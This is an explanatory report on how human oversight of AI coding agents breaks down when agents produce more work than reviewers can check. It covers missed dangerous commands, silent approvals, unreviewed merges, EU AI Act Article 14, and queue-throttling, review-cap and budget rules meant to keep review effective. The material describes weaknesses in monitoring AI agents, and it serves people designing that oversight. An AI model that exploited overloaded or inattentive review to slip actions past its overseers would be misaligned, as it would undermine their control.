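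People who rarely review actions may also lose the skill to judge the difficult ones. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from writing code rather than approving actions. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. If skills do fade, known-bad test items could also serve as practice.

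### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An agent that screens job applicants could fall into this category, while an ordinary coding agent probably would not. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system safely.

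Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, however, and the article sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require a person to approve every action. A company could record a named approver for every decision and still struggle to call its oversight effective if reviewers miss most test items.

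These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the international law firm Orrick, reports that amendments now in force moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council of the EU announcement, gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

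Two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A second reviewer helps only if both pay attention. If each missed errors as often as Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 75% of errors.

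## When agents produce work faster than people can review it

Even if a team fixes its stalled approvals and tests its reviewers' attention, its agents may still produce more than those reviewers can read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at a software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company gives its developers AI coding tools with no limit on tokens. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month.

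### Twice the output per developer

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers' own use of AI explains about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it was also due to AI. Spending on Claude Code rose much faster than output, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request.

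The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human-written comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Percentages understate the change because the total also tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the figures imply roughly this:

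| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so commented reviews rose about 10% per person. Each person therefore did about as much careful reviewing as before, and nearly all of the extra work got a silent approval or no human review. A reviewer can still read carefully before approving silently, so the middle row doesn't measure inattention directly.

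### Longer waits for a real review

AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for their first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from that review to a final decision. They drew 9% more comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision, so extra repairs probably didn't cause the delay. The AI-written changes could have been more difficult, since the comparison adjusts for size but not difficulty.

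Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than 66 hours from first commit to merge at the worst point in 2025. That figure fell in early 2026 because more pull requests merged without a commented human review. For those that had one, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. A team that tracks only its overall merge time would miss this delay, so it should report the time for reviewed and unreviewed work separately.

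### What a steady revert rate can't show

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if reviewers had started letting through much more faulty code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the unreviewed code was as good as the old code. By the study's estimates, reverts per developer rose by 40% while pull requests rose by 80%, so the share of pull requests that were reverted fell by about a fifth. Bug-fix pull requests rose by 160%, faster than feature pull requests, and the researchers had no issue records to show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

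Reverts also count only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they miss unnoticed security holes and working code that nobody on the team understands. AI-written pull requests were about six percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier work, but the study doesn't measure how often people later undid the AI-written changes.

The company is also unusual in having unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories, and its developers chose how much to use AI.

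### Decision times in public repositories

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 popular public repositories. People merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, and 6.9% were still open. The median time to a decision was under one hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. The averages were higher, at about 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for the other two, because a few requests took weeks.

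People give the agents different work, so these differences don't show that Codex writes code that is easier to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that people generally merged work on narrow, well-defined tasks more often than work that required broad knowledge of a project. An agent that mostly corrects typos would get faster decisions than one that redesigns a database, even from the same reviewers.

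Their study covered closed pull requests in popular Python repositories, and its merge rates differ sharply from those in the larger sample:

| Agent | Median decision time | Merged, all languages | Merged, Python, closed requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Under 1 hour | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| Devin | 9 hours | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 13 hours | 43.0% | 69.4% |

Devin has a higher merge rate than Copilot in one sample and a much lower one in the other. Leaving out open pull requests partly explains why Copilot's rate is higher in the second sample, but not why Devin's is lower, because leaving them out can only raise a merge rate. The choice of repositories must matter a good deal.

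Open requests also distort the decision times. If a fifth of an agent's requests are still open, half of its resolved requests are only 40% of the total, so the published median is closer to the time by which 40% of all requests had an answer. Copilot had an unusually large share of open requests, so its true median is probably longer than 13 hours.

A quick decision may also involve no review at all. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests in its public sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. In the company, the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%. Nobody has established why, though the company had a target for merged pull requests.

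Even the term "reviewed" is ambiguous. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in the public sample, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written work gets more independent review than human-written work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. A company that compares its own review times with published ones should first settle this definition, then compare similar tasks and include pull requests that are still open.

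### Letting the queue slow the agents

Most controls on a review queue apply to the reviewers, but a team can also control the agents. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk level and period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow the agents, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. They give no thresholds, so each team has to choose its own.

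Take the three reviewers who can finish 60 requests an hour and normally receive 50. One morning, agents that tidy up old code start sending another 25 an hour. The team's rule could be:

- When 30 requests are waiting, low-priority agents finish their current tasks but start no new ones.
- When 60 are waiting, low-priority agents save their progress and stop at once, and the system calls a backup reviewer.
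- When fewer than 5 have been waiting for half an hour, the paused agents restart a few at a time.

The queue grows by 15 an hour, so it reaches 30 after two hours and triggers the first step. If each tidying task takes an hour, about 25 are in progress at that point, and their requests arrive over the next hour. The queue therefore grows to 45, then shrinks by 10 an hour and clears four and a half hours later. Without any rule, 120 requests would be waiting after eight hours, and a new request would wait two hours.

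The rule's main weakness is the delay between pausing agents and seeing fewer requests. A team can reduce it by counting low-priority tasks in progress as well as requests in the queue. In the example, that total would pass 30 within minutes. This works like reserving money before a model call, because the agent starts only if reviewers are likely to have time for the result.

The gap between the thresholds for pausing and restarting also matters, because agents that stopped at 30 and restarted at 29 would switch on and off all day. If they all restarted together, their requests would probably arrive together.

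Pausing agents delays less work than it seems to, because the reviewers finish 60 requests an hour whether 30 or 300 are waiting. The paused agents would only have added to the queue. Stopping an agent mid-task can make its next call more expensive, because its cached context may expire. With 50,000 tokens of context at $3 per million, the next call would cost 15 cents in input instead of 1.5 cents. Pausing between tasks avoids this extra cost.

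The rule gives every department an incentive to call its agents high-priority, so someone other than the agents' owners should assign the priorities. The rule should also limit how long a low-priority agent can stay paused, so that the documentation still gets written.

### Four alternatives to pausing agents

The obvious alternative is to add reviewers, which works for a one-off surge but less well for steady growth. The company's pull requests tripled in a little over a year. At that pace, doubling the number of reviewers would have absorbed about eight months of growth, even if the new reviewers had been fully trained from their first day.

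Sampling means reviewing only a random share of the work. It is useful for measuring quality. If reviewers find no serious faults in 300 randomly chosen changes, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1%. But sampling offers little protection, because someone who reads a fifth of the changes will catch at most a fifth of the faults on average. It suits work that is easy to undo, such as internal documentation, and is a bad way to supervise payments.

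The company coped mostly by automating review. Automated review scales with the agents, but it adds to the token bill, has the blind spots described in the previous section, and needs people to keep testing it. Reid and colleagues suggest still reserving a proportion of decisions for people, partly so that they keep their skills.

The last option is to reject work before anyone reviews it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience. Respondents wanted pull requests to have a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. They were more likely to postpone a request, send it elsewhere or reject it if it lacked these, but they didn't reject requests simply because an AI had written them. These are survey answers, so reviewers may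 act differently when they are busy.

A program can check some of this, such as whether there is a named owner or a maximum size is exceeded, without using reviewers' time, but it can't check whether the owner understands the code. Rejection also comes after the agent has spent the money, which averaged about $19 per pull request at this company, so it is cheaper to turn down a vague task before the agent starts.

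For routine overload, pausing low-priority agents is the best first response because it is quick, takes little effort and is easy to reverse. If the agents are paused most of the time, the team has a lasting shortage of reviewer time and has to decide which work to stop doing or to accept without human review.

### A cap moves the shortage to admission

*Flow-by-Flow* examines that lasting shortage in patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit AI-written work. It describes the requirement as

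V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions, L is the review time each one needs and C is the available review time. If volume grows by 30% a year and reviewers have no other source of relief, doubling their number delays the overload by only ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

The proposal caps review time, for example at 100 hours a week, which protects reviewers even if the institution badly misjudges how long the work will take. If submissions are harder than expected, reviewers finish fewer of them rather than working longer.

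The cap doesn't limit the backlog. If the institution admits 120 hours of work a week, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week and exceeds 1,000 hours after a year. To keep the backlog stable, the institution can admit no more than 100 hours of work a week on average, which is 83% of current demand. If demand grows by 30% a year, that share falls to 64% after one year and 22% after five. Review time is still short, but where reviewers used to read hurriedly, somebody now has to decide which work to admit.

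That is still an improvement, because people can see and dispute an admission rule. The preprint server arXiv, for instance, limited each submitter to two submissions a month in 2026. A limit on numbers alone invites people to put more into each submission, so the proposal also scores submissions on features that a program can count:

score = max(1, x₁) × max(1, x₂) × …

Each x is a feature's count divided by its usual value. A patent application with twice the usual number of claims and three times the usual length scores 6. A score above a set threshold makes the submission harder to admit. The full formula can give the features different weights. Nobody has tested the score against real review times.

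The median pull request at the company also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the reviewers' load rose by more than the number of requests did.

In a simulation, the full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. That result depends on assumed parameter ranges, and the advantage mostly disappears if submitters learn to evade the score within about six years. A company has an easier problem than a patent office because it controls its own agents. It can give each department a weekly allowance of review hours and let the department choose which agents use them.

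### A simulated team of developers and agents

Using fewer agents would reduce the amount of work to review, but also the amount finished. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (October 2026) searches for the team with the lowest cost per finished feature, including salaries, tokens and the damage from bugs that reach customers. It simulates two-year projects in 432 scenarios with different developers, project speeds, agents and bug costs. In the middle settings, a developer costs $150,000 a year, an agent's tokens for one feature cost $3.80, and a major bug that reaches customers costs $300,000.

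Agents escalate between 1% and 3% of their completed tasks to a developer, who needs two hours for each in the middle setting. Developers get to these only after they have talked to colleagues, supervised agents and reviewed design proposals. Unanswered escalations then make everything else worse. If the project has no other accumulated problems, the middle settings give

backlog share = escalations waiting / escalations the team could clear in a full week (at most 1)

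agent speed = 1 − 0.23 × (backlog share)^1.5

Two developers could clear 40 escalations in a week if they did nothing else. With 20 waiting, agents work 8% slower and produce 8% more bugs and escalations per task. Both figures rise to 23% with 40 waiting. Neglecting the queue therefore leads to more escalations, though in the model the effect stops growing once 40 are waiting.

No single mix of developers and agents was best. Mixed teams were typically cheaper than teams of people alone when the agents were highly capable, but weak agents gave no consistent advantage. Finding bugs took 61% of the agent budget. With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers spent a median of 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs and left new features to the agents. At realistic project speeds, the best teams still spent more on developers than on agents.

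The result was more sensitive to the agents' ability than to the price of tokens because major bugs are so expensive. At $300,000 per major bug, preventing one would cover the token costs of almost 79,000 features.

The simulation probably understates the need for human reviewers. In its mixed teams, agents do all the code review and developers don't check those reviews, so a quarter of one developer's time is enough to run a project that delivers 75 features a week. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, human review was the bottleneck. The simulation also captures little of the effect of delay, because it counts a feature as finished while its escalation is still waiting, and waiting agents use no tokens.

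### A spending limit that fills the review queue

Spending limits can overload reviewers if every agent that reaches its limit asks a person for more money. Suppose the agents overseen by the three reviewers run 100 sessions an hour, and one healthy session in ten reaches the limit. That adds 10 requests an hour to the usual 50, which puts the reviewers at 100% of capacity, and the average wait keeps growing. A limit that only one session in a hundred reaches would add one request an hour and raise the average wait from 4.2 to 4.9 minutes.

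Limits also tend to stop many sessions at the same time. If costs vary as much as in Smékal's reruns of a single task, a 20% price rise would increase the share of sessions that reach the first limit from 10% to about 26%. The reviewers would then receive 76 requests an hour, and the queue would grow by 16 requests an hour, even though the agents' behaviour had not changed.

The system can grant small budget extensions automatically, so that no one has to review them. When the review queue is full, a session that needs more money can save its work and stop without submitting a request. The system can also combine requests with a common cause, so that a reviewer decides once whether to raise all the limits by 20%.

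### Retries that spend money during a wait

Delay can raise spending as well. Some agents keep calling the model during a wait to check whether an answer has arrived. Suppose an agent with 50,000 tokens of context asks for approval at 5 p.m., and a reviewer answers at 9 a.m. Leaving out the small additions from each check, the input costs at $3 per million tokens are:

| How the agent waits | Model calls | Input cost |
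|---|---|---|
| Checks every ten minutes, after the cache has expired | 96 | $14.40 |
| Checks every four minutes, with the cache still active | 240 | $3.60 |
| The surrounding program waits and calls the model once | 1 | $0.15 |

Checking more often is cheaper here because each call keeps the five-minute cache from expiring. But it is far better to have an ordinary program check a database for the answer, since that uses no tokens.

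The two problems can make each other worse. If the session in the first row has $5 left in its budget, the checks use it up by about 10:30 p.m. If the agent must always ask a person, it then files a second request, for more money to keep waiting for an answer to the first.

Repeated requests can overwhelm reviewers who were keeping up. With three reviewers and 50 requests an hour, 13% of requests wait more than ten minutes. If an agent sends a duplicate of each request that waits that long, and duplicates take as long to review as originals, arrivals rise to about 56.5 an hour and half of all requests wait more than ten minutes. If half of the original requests then produce a duplicate, arrivals reach 75 an hour, which is more than the 60 that the reviewers can handle, even though the number of real decisions hasn't changed.

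These figures are calculated rather than measured in a live system, but the remedy is simple enough to adopt without waiting for a study. Once the program reaches the approval gate, it should stop calling the model and reuse the open request, as it should after a crash. A reminder can then change the request's priority or notify a backup reviewer without adding another item to the queue.
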